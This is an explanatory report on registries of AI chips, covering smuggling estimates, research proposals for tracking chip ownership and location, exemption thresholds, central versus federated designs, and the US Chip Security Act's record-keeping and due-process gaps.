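# Registries of AI hardware: privacy, shared governance, due process and access

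## What an AI hardware registry is and what it would record

An AI hardware registry is a maintained record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Governments keep similar records of land, cars and ships. For AI chips, the idea exists mostly as proposals and partial measures. Researchers have published proposals since 2023. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already runs a service that can locate them.

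An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, is the usual reference point. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same kind of work. Ordinary gaming cards do not count, although Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics chips.

Very few firms can make AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research group that tracks AI hardware, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips and have TSMC make them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that TSMC packages with the processor, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips' finest features. The main exception is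 Huawei, whose chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. Its chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

People propose to govern AI through its hardware largely because chips are easier to control and monitor than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, that their computing power is easy to measure, that a large cluster uses too much electricity to hide easily, and that only a handful of firms supply the parts.

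### Why governments want to know who holds the chips

The most pressing reason for a registry is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times since, mostly to tighten them, though it partly loosened them in late 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps a blacklist that exporters check their buyers against. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that this was a weak defence, because neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. A smuggler could set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators could need years to expose it. Honest buyers were also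 affected, since officials who cannot tell one holder from another have to apply their rules to everybody.

Another reason for a registry is to help governments oversee very large training runs. Several governments place duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, so a list of everyone with access to that many would identify the organisations able to attempt one, but not which of them were doing so.

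Treaties are a more distant prospect. If states agreed to limit the largest training runs, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and chips are among the few inputs an inspector could count. Even without a treaty, a government needs some count of chips to judge whether its own controls work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme (identity checks like those banks run on new clients), or something similar, to enforce its existing policies and learn how buyers evade them.

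### How many chips exist, and how many smugglers have moved

Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so the public count is an estimate. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. It bases its estimates on company accounts, prices, analysts' figures and press reports. For most of the 90% intervals in the database, the top is about twice the bottom. The total also includes some chips that were not in use, because some delivered chips were still waiting to be installed and the database does not subtract retired ones.

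Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. They divide the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The chips sold by the end of 2025 also happen to total about 20 million in this unit. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of those were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. These figures are going out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs worth another 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

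Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. That is a little over 2% of the 20 million, or 1% to 5% across the interval. The estimate is higher in H100-equivalents, at 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million), because the smuggled chips were newer than average. This would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

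Epoch AI estimated these numbers in two ways. The first starts from diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or disappeared. The analysts lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up for cases nobody has caught. The second method starts from the grey market inside China, and multiplies a guess at the number of dealers by a guess at how many chips each sells in a year. Evidence on this market is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called its data patchy and probably unreliable.

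The least certain number in the estimate is the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the analyst Aqib Zakaria are similar, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. It seems safe to say "several hundred thousand", but not to be more exact.

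### Ownership, location and use

Discussions of chip tracking often conflate three measures that differ greatly in how intrusive they are. An ownership record links a chip to a legal person and is only as reliable as the declarations behind it. Location verification tests whether the chip is where its owner says it is, either by inspection or by remote measurement. In the remote version that CNAS describes, the chip responds to a short signal from servers in known places, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server. This can be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position or anything about its work. Workload monitoring is much more intrusive because it examines what the chips compute. Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry and workload monitoring as separate policies, and a government could adopt one without the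 other.

A registry needs to record who owns each chip, and it needs location checks if people are to trust it. It does not need to record what a chip is computing. However, a registry of owners and locations would not show that a Chinese company was renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips' owner and location would remain as declared. Such rental is generally legal under current US rules, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, and Epoch AI excludes it from its smuggling figures.

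Paperwork and location checks also fail in different ways. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and shipped them to China after the inspectors had correctly confirmed their location.

### From factory to scrap

A registry entry tracks a chip throughout its life, starting at manufacture, when the designer or the factory assigns a serial number. This stage is the easiest to cover because so few companies are involved.

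Sales are harder to record. A chip usually goes into a server, which a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell sells to a cloud company or a reseller, so the registry entry may change hands more than once before anyone switches the machine on. Installation then ties the chip to a building. Some of the largest alleged diversions took place between sale and installation. US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that, according to the indictment, could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. If installation reports had been due within a few months of each sale, a registry would probably have flagged that buyer early on.

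Resale reopens the entry. Both seller and buyer have to report, or the record goes stale with the first owner's name still on it.

A chip's record ends when the chip is scrapped. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so many of the chips sold in the boom after 2022 will soon leave service. If the registry didn't record scrapping, it would fill up with chips that no longer exist. But if it accepted reports of scrapping without checking them, smuggled chips could easily be listed as scrapped, so a custodian might ask for proof of destruction.

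### One entry, and whom it could hurt

The entry below is invented. It describes one chip that a cloud company owns and a university uses.

| Field | Sample entry | Who could suffer from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 1654-0923-07718 | The designer, if rivals can infer its output from the run of numbers; an honest owner, if a smuggler copies the number onto another chip's papers |
| Model | Nvidia H100 | The owner, since an attacker learns which known flaws to try |
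| Owner | Example Cloud Ltd | The owner, whose capacity rivals can add up |
| End user | A university cancer institute | The institute, if its project is sensitive; the cloud company, whose client list competitors would like to have |
| Site | Hall 2 of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia | The data centre and its staff, through theft or sabotage |
| Date | Installed 3 March 2026 | The owner, whose rate of growth the dates show |

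A single row reveals little, but a full list sorted by end user would show how much computing power each AI developer has. Outsiders currently have only rough estimates of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% interval of about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. A competitor with a leaked registry could replace that range with a specific number. The owner column would be a poor substitute for the end-user column because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from cloud companies. The end-user field is therefore both the most useful to a regulator and the most sensitive.

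Secrecy about sites is of limited value to the largest operators, because Epoch AI already finds and measures big data centres from news reports, satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. A registry leak would do more damage to smaller sites that nobody has mapped, and it would also make public which hardware each hall contains.

### Four questions to put to any registry

A registry can disclose different information to different people, rather than being fully open or fully secret. A customs officer may need to know only whether a serial number is valid and the chip is allowed to travel. A yes-or-no answer would be enough, and it would not reveal the registrant, the person or organisation whose chips the entry describes. A regulator watching for large training runs needs totals for each user but has little need to know which data-centre hall the chips are in.

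A custodian is any body that holds some or all of a registry's records. In a central registry, a single custodian, perhaps a government agency, keeps every entry. This makes searching easy, but it also creates one target for thieves and gives one body a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of commercial and strategic information and the concentration of power among the main risks of governing computing power. In a federated registry, several custodians, for instance one per country, each keep their own entries and answer one another's queries under common rules. A registry's founding document, the charter, sets its purposes, members, powers, votes and limits.

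Federation depends on the custodians comparing their records, because a discrepancy might not be visible in either record alone. Trade statistics provide an example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A registry can also lead to a registrant being wrongly accused. Mismatches between its records and the actual hardware will be common, and many will have mundane explanations, such as a mistyped number or a server away for repair. Others will stay ambiguous for a long time. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 make up almost a third of the chips in Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversion, yet Epoch AI's model allows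 for the possibility that none of them went to China. An official who sees such a gap can take an adverse action, meaning a decision that harms the registrant, such as refusing a licence or halting a shipment. The registrant should get due process in return, which means notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and independent review.

A registry could shut out universities, small firms and public bodies in poorer countries, which need computing power but own little of it, because the paperwork would burden them much more than large companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they have compliance departments that would handle the forms easily. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such schemes. That would spare most of the smaller organisations,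 but smugglers could exploit the exemption, because many already trade in small quantities. Reporters who investigated the Chinese grey market in 2024 found many sellers who dealt in a few dozen chips at a time.

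## Research proposals for a registry of AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one of the earliest registries of AI chips, as part of a scheme for enforcing rules on how companies and states train AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Chips would occasionally save traces of the model they were training, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden training run. The inspectors would need a complete list of chips to sample from, so the scheme includes a "chip owner directory" that ties each chip's permanent ID to its owner.

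If the forbidden part of a training run took 10²⁵ operations, it would occupy about 3,900 H100s running at full speed for a month. If q is the share of all registered chips that took part in the run and kept a trace of it, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 million H100s on the registry, close to the world's stock in late 2025, and each chip saving a trace every ten days on average, q would be about 1 in 5,500. Inspectors would then have to examine about 12,600 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 150 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. Sampling from any registry would miss a run that used only older, unregistered chips.

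### Who would report, and to whom

Shavit's directory would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could monitor the production lines and count the chips. Each holder would then pass the unfinished chips to the next under a chain of custody, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would name the final buyer, and the entry would change whenever the owner resold or damaged a chip. A consortium of governments would run the system, much as the IAEA carries out inspections for its member states.

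Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry that gives more of the work to the companies that make and sell chips. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a new cutting-edge chip to a ledger. Auditors could then use the ledger to find the point where a diverted chip left the legal market and who is liable. Each chip would need a tamper-proof identifier, and adding one cheaply is still an open problem. One idea is to use the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip as a fingerprint. A factory might also make "ghost chips" that it never reports. Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely, and suggest that auditors could detect it from unexplained purchases of raw materials.

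*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a registry the United States could set up by itself. Chip companies would register what they make, later holders would report transfers, and BIS would keep the records. Getting chip companies to register looked easy in 2024, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and BIS would have needed the cooperation of only two or three firms. But that share counts only chips for sale, and Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own chips and rented out time on them. Since only about half of all AI chips are Nvidia's, a registry limited to Nvidia and AMD would now miss a large part of the total. Adding Google and Amazon would close most of the gap, and should not be hard because both are American companies.

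Requiring reports of transfers abroad is harder. American law obliges American organisations to report transfers of some military goods, but Cheng found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between themselves. BIS might rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to deny future chips to anyone who refused to report. Cheng expected allies to object to this as American surveillance. The president could order BIS to set up the registry, but BIS was badly underfunded and only Congress could give it more money.

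Some of this work is out of date. Cheng considered on-chip security features hard to implement and probably easy to bypass, and so left them out of the likely policy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), however, proposes basing remote location checks on features that advanced chips already have.

### From recording chips to controlling them

Cheng argued that a registry would do little harm to innovation because it would not stop anyone from buying or using a chip. In the same report, Cheng acknowledged that a registry would make later restrictions easier, such as a limit on how much computing power one organisation may hold. Both points seem right, and owners have reason to worry about the second because several later proposals include such restrictions from the start.

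*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, then tracking them with security cameras or remote checks. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

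*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. It places a global registry inside a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above a set size. The registry would track important components and buyers as well as finished chips. Under *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), every new chip in scope would go from the factory to a controlled facility, and officials would by default refuse any transfer outside the system. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and could steer small buyers towards cloud services.

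Mistakes are much more harmful to registrants under these later proposals. If the registry only keeps records, a mistyped serial number leads to a letter and perhaps an inspection. If a chip's location must be verified before it will run, a network fault or a wrong entry could shut down a hospital's servers before anyone there had a chance to explain.

Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards including judicial review, inspectors general, consumer advocates inside the regulator, whistleblower protection and public consultation on new rules. They want lawmakers to write these into statute where possible. Most of them protect people against bad rules or corrupt officials. Judicial review is the one that would help a company whose shipment is stuck at a border, but the chips may lose much of their value before a court rules. Some of Shavit's rules put the burden on the owner. Refusing to cooperate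 would count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and if an owner reported many chips lost or destroyed, the consortium could investigate whether the owner was lying.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 mechanisms are to deployment, on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", which means that the registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. It rates on-chip counters that measure how much a chip computes one step lower. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips had them.

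The rating for registries is plausible, but it is based on published descriptions rather than a trial, and it covers only the engineering. A database of serial numbers is not difficult to build, but persuading resellers in a dozen countries to report honestly may well be difficult, and the scale does not measure that. The number of proposals that treat a registry as feasible is also weaker evidence than it might be, because they draw on one another. For instance, Shavit commented on drafts of Sastry and colleagues' paper, which cites Shavit for the idea of the registry.

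### How small is too small to register?

Sastry and colleagues asked how far a registry could exempt small users, but left the question open. A simple answer would be to exempt every data centre that draws less than 1 megawatt. An H100 uses about a kilowatt, including its share of server and cooling power, so the threshold would be roughly 1,000 H100s. A university with a 64-chip cluster drawing about 64 kilowatts would have nothing to register, while a cloud firm with 5,000 chips in one building, drawing about 5 megawatts, would have to register them.

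The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also sets a threshold at 1,000 H100-equivalents, but it would disrupt smaller clusters more than larger ones. Owners could keep their chips if they housed them in facilities that met monitoring and security requirements. Clusters below the threshold would have to move into a manageable number of such facilities, while data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they were if their operators could install the necessary equipment.

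The university would therefore still own its 64 chips but would have to send them away and use them remotely, and only for permitted activities. The treaty's example is inference (running a finished model), so a laboratory that trains its own models would need to find out whether training was allowed. The cloud firm's 5,000 chips fall between the two size bands, but the general requirement would still apply, so the firm would have to bring its building up to standard or move the chips.

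For comparison, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a much higher threshold, which applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast internal networking. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of the 16-bit operations common in training, so this came to about 100,000 H100s. Shavit, by contrast, suggested exempting only individual buyers, so long as they held a small fraction of all chips.

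| Rule | University with 64 H100s | Cloud firm with 5,000 H100s in one building |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 (about 100,000 H100s) | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |
| Registry of data centres above 1 MW (about 1,000 H100s) | Nothing to register | Registers |
| Shavit's directory, with individuals exempt | On the list | On the list |
| Draft treaty | Keeps its chips but moves them to a monitored facility | Upgrades its building or moves its chips |

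Which of these is reasonable depends on the registry's purpose. If the aim is to spot large training runs, the 1-megawatt line separates these two organisations fairly well. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At 30% of peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, the cloud firm's chips could reach that figure in about eleven weeks, while the university's would need more than sixteen years.

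Someone could avoid the registry, though, by splitting up the hardware. Ten sites with 900 chips each would all fall below the threshold. If they could train one model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks, but in practice they would lose some. Scher and Thiergart still take the possibility seriously, and give a 5,000-chip cluster as an example of one that could contribute to a larger run. They conclude that a treaty between rival states may have to cover even relatively small data centres.

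American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000, and the rule counts related payments together, so a customer cannot avoid it by paying in instalments. Sastry and colleagues mention this rule for a different purpose, but a chip registry could also count related sites together. That would make it harder for owners to avoid registration by splitting their chips among sites. The registry would still have to work out which sites were related, which is difficult if an owner holds them through ten shell companies.

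A threshold of 1,000 chips would be close to useless for export control, because many smugglers deal in smaller quantities. It would also be too high for some of the more ambitious treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to stop people from using AI models for forbidden research, and notes that running a model takes relatively few chips. Checks on how people use models would therefore give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

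It may be better to list every chip and apply the size limit only to owners' duties. Sellers could report the serial number and first buyer of each chip, while only large owners would file regular updates and admit inspectors. The university would then appear in the registry but have nothing to file unless it sold or scrapped its chips. This would help against smuggling and take little of small owners' time. But the registry would hold data on thousands of small organisations that a simple cut-off would have excluded, so it would matter more who keeps the records.

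Any such limit would also need regular revision, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. A limit set in megawatts would allow more computation over time, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

### The case for and against a central registry

The best argument for a central registry is that it can list each chip exactly once. If a German company sells 5,000 chips to an Indian one, a clerk changes the owner's name in the central registry and the total stays the same. If Germany and India keep separate registries, India may add the chips a month before Germany removes them, so they are counted twice for that month. It would be worse if Germany removed the chips and India never added them, because they would vanish from the records, which is what a smuggler would want. Either error would also distort a random sample like the one in Shavit's scheme.

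Speed is a weaker argument for a central registry. A list of 20 million chips is small for a modern database, and a customs officer checking one serial number can wait a few seconds for several custodians to reply. A central registry would be a real advantage to an investigator looking for patterns, such as one buyer using ten company names in ten countries, because that search is slow and awkward if each country has to run its own part.

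But anyone who controlled the registry, or broke into it, could run the same search on an honest company. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator which collected reports on large-scale computing would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and state espionage. Even one employee who left the regulator for a competitor could take valuable knowledge along. Their warning concerns reports on how much computing power developers use, which are more sensitive than a list of owners, but a registry that names the end user of each chip would reveal much of the same information.

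Control of the data is a separate problem from theft. Sastry and colleagues fear that powerful companies could capture a central authority and that governments could use its powers to suppress dissent. A more immediate problem is that other countries may be unwilling to report to an authority that belongs to one country. Cheng expected that allies might resent reporting their companies' purchases to BIS, and it is hard to imagine China reporting to it at all.

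Under Shavit's consortium, several governments would share control of the registry, so no single one would own the data, but there would still be one directory to steal. Splitting the records among several custodians would limit what a thief could get from any one of them, but it would also create more places to attack, some of them probably poorly secured. This would therefore make a registry safer only if every custodian met a decent security standard.

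The custodians could avoid double counting without keeping all the records in one place by sharing an index that contained only each chip's serial number and the name of its custodian. When the German company sold its chips, the index would show Germany as responsible until India accepted them, so the chips would always be in exactly one registry. A stolen copy of the index would reveal roughly how many chips each custodian was responsible for, but not who owned them or where they were. Investigators would have to ask each custodian separately instead of searching every country's records at once.

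## The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Department build a central registry of exported AI chips. Only a few lines of the bill cover this power, and most of the public debate has been about location tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. Its main sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

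### The power to keep a record

Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, provides for the registry. It would let the Secretary of Commerce verify "the ownership and location" of chips that have gone abroad and "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products" that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Anyone licensed to export the chips would have to supply "the information needed to maintain the record" if Commerce asked.

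The required fields are location and end user. Commerce could leave out the owner's name, but it would probably want to include it. The end user is the most sensitive field in a registry, yet the introduced text has no rules about which officials may see the record, how long Commerce may keep an entry, or whether it may share entries with other agencies or governments.

Commerce could also choose not to keep a record. Laiba Rehman, a campaigner with no legal background, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the record should be compulsory because it would help catch smugglers now and might help verify a treaty later. The argument is reasonable, but a compulsory record with no privacy rules would be worse for registrants than an optional one.

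### What exporters would have to do

The bill covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under certain export classification numbers. Its requirements apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country. A chip already in Malaysia when the rules took effect would not be subject to them until someone moved it to another country or resold it. Chips that stay in the United States are exempt, so the registry would miss a large share of the world's computing power.

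Before any of these transfers, the chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that verifies its location. Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to impose this requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or a physical safeguard. Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment.

Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Because this duty would cover only what a licence holder learns, a seller that never asked about its chips again would have little to report unless the location checks revealed a problem.

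Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would assess whether to add further mechanisms. As introduced, the bill required them to examine "workload verification methods" and ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work. If the Secretary judged any mechanism appropriate, Commerce would have to require it within two years of completing the assessment. That version would therefore have let the government go from recording where chips are to monitoring what they compute, and perhaps to disabling them, without another vote in Congress.

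### Inspections, certificates or remote checks

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, gave Commerce several ways to secure a chip:

- Auditors could periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States could periodically certify that it still had all its chips, provided that it kept continuous and secure control of them.
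- A trusted server could check a chip's location remotely.
- Commerce could accept any other method that located the chip with "significant confidence".

These options would reveal different amounts of information and suit different owners. An American cloud company with 5,000 chips in Johor could certify that they were all there without installing tracking software. A Malaysian company with the same chips in Johor would have to admit auditors or use remote checks, unless Commerce approved something else.

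Huizenga partly addressed this in June 2026 with a longer version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would also accept certificates from other organisations that Commerce considers reliable. But the condition on certificates still refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear how a Malaysian company would meet it.

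The amendment would also let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. For example, a university with a few dozen chips could send in an inventory once a year, while a new cloud company with no track record might have to run remote checks. This could spare small users a lot of work. But it would give officials wide discretion over which countries and companies to trust, and the amendment doesn't require them to explain a decision to the company it affects.

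Rehman mainly objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic". Owners who know when the auditors are coming can bring the chips back for the day, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The bill would allow such visits but doesn't require them. Surprise visits might have helped in CNAS's Malaysian case, where the smuggler moved the chips after an inspection, though a single visit before the move would have found nothing wrong.

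### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. The table compares that version with the introduced text, the July 2025 draft and Huizenga's June 2026 amendment.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
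|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Compulsory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Compulsory, when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require them when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
| Commerce's record of chips | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
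| Who must supply data on request | Licence holders | Licence holders | Also unlicensed firms that produce, sell or transfer the chips | Anyone who designs, makes, guards, sells or distributes exported chips |
| Further mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The record-keeping power survived every revision and became broader. The introduced text let Commerce demand data only from licence holders, but the June amendment extended this to almost anyone who handled a chip on its way to a foreign buyer, including a foreign reseller. Cheng had found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between themselves, and this clause would come close to setting one. Refusing to provide the data would violate US export law. Commerce would have less leverage over a reseller set up for a single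 shipment than over one that wanted to keep buying American chips.

The location checks, however, became less intrusive. The bill as introduced required mechanisms that verify a chip's location. In the March and June versions, a mechanism only has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A remote check could give a yes-or-no result for this. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds.

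Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, has said that chips leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That would take much less information than the record the bill allows, which covers the location and end user of every chip. If Commerce wanted only to catch diversion, it could run the location checks and record very little information, but no version of the bill requires this.

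The June amendment also drops workload verification and ways to modify stolen chips from the methods that Commerce must examine. But the list includes "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so a future Secretary could bring both back.

### Confidentiality and kill switches

Under the bill as introduced, Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" only when it requires further mechanisms after the later assessment. The clause does not cover the first round of location checks or the record. The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment add cybersecurity to the clause but leave its scope much the same.

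The June amendment gives the record some protection by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the public release of licence applications and similar information unless the Secretary finds that release would be in the national interest. This would probably stop a competitor from obtaining much of the record through a freedom of information request, but it would do little to stop hackers, or officials who use the data for other purposes.

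The June amendment also requires Commerce to ask the public how companies should share information securely, and to explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the export of data. Commerce could respond to such laws by letting a foreign government or a local company hold the detailed records and answer questions about them. That would be a small step towards a federated registry, but the amendment calls only for "flexibility" and leaves the details to the regulations.

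The July 2025 draft was the first version to mention kill switches, which disable a chip by remote command, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Under a clause that the June amendment keeps, nothing in the law may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works. Commerce would therefore have no duty to require a kill switch, but it could still try to impose one under its other export-control powers, which the June amendment leaves intact. To be sure that Commerce could never switch off their chips, owners would need a clause that forbids Commerce to require such a mechanism.

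### If the record is wrong

None of the three texts, which are the bill as introduced, the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment, gives registrants a right to see their own entry, correct it, or appeal a decision based on it. Their provisions for public consultation cover only the general rules, so they would not help a company whose entry is wrong.

Suppose a distributor reports the wrong end user for a batch of chips in Johor, and Commerce's record then links a cancer institute's chips to a company on the blacklist. The institute didn't supply the data and may not know the record exists. The bill wouldn't require Commerce to tell it. The first sign of the mistake might be the failure of its supplier's next licence application, and the institute would have to guess the reason.

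One clause in the March and June versions comes closest to providing a chance to answer. It requires the rules to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism after a failed location check, before anyone has to report the chip to BIS. This would help with a network fault or a broken server, but not with a false tip or a clerical error in the record.

Registrants may find it harder to get a judge to review an adverse action under the June amendment than under the introduced text. The amendment applies section 1762 of the 2018 Act, which the introduced text doesn't mention. That section exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

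The bill as introduced required a licence holder to have some positive evidence of diversion before it reported a chip. The March version would require it to report any chip that a mechanism could not clear by the end of the repair time. If a million chips abroad were checked monthly and 0.1% of them stayed unconfirmed for ordinary reasons, BIS would receive reports on 1,000 chips a month, nearly all of which had not been diverted. Officials would have to decide which reports to pursue, and the bill sets no standard of proof for that decision.

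### The route to the defence bill

The sponsors have relied on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, to pass the bill. In July 2026 the Senate's leaders put the bill into a package of changes to their NDAA, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The Senate's NDAA stalled after Democrats blocked debate on it on 14 July over the Iran war and the size of the budget. The House passed its own NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

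The bill's chances improved in November, after the Democrats won control of the next Congress and media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. By then the Senate's NDAA included all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep them in the final version. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In March, however, Huizenga said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release that the administration had given technical help with the Chip Security Act.

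Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for about half a century, so the bill will very likely become law if it stays in the package.

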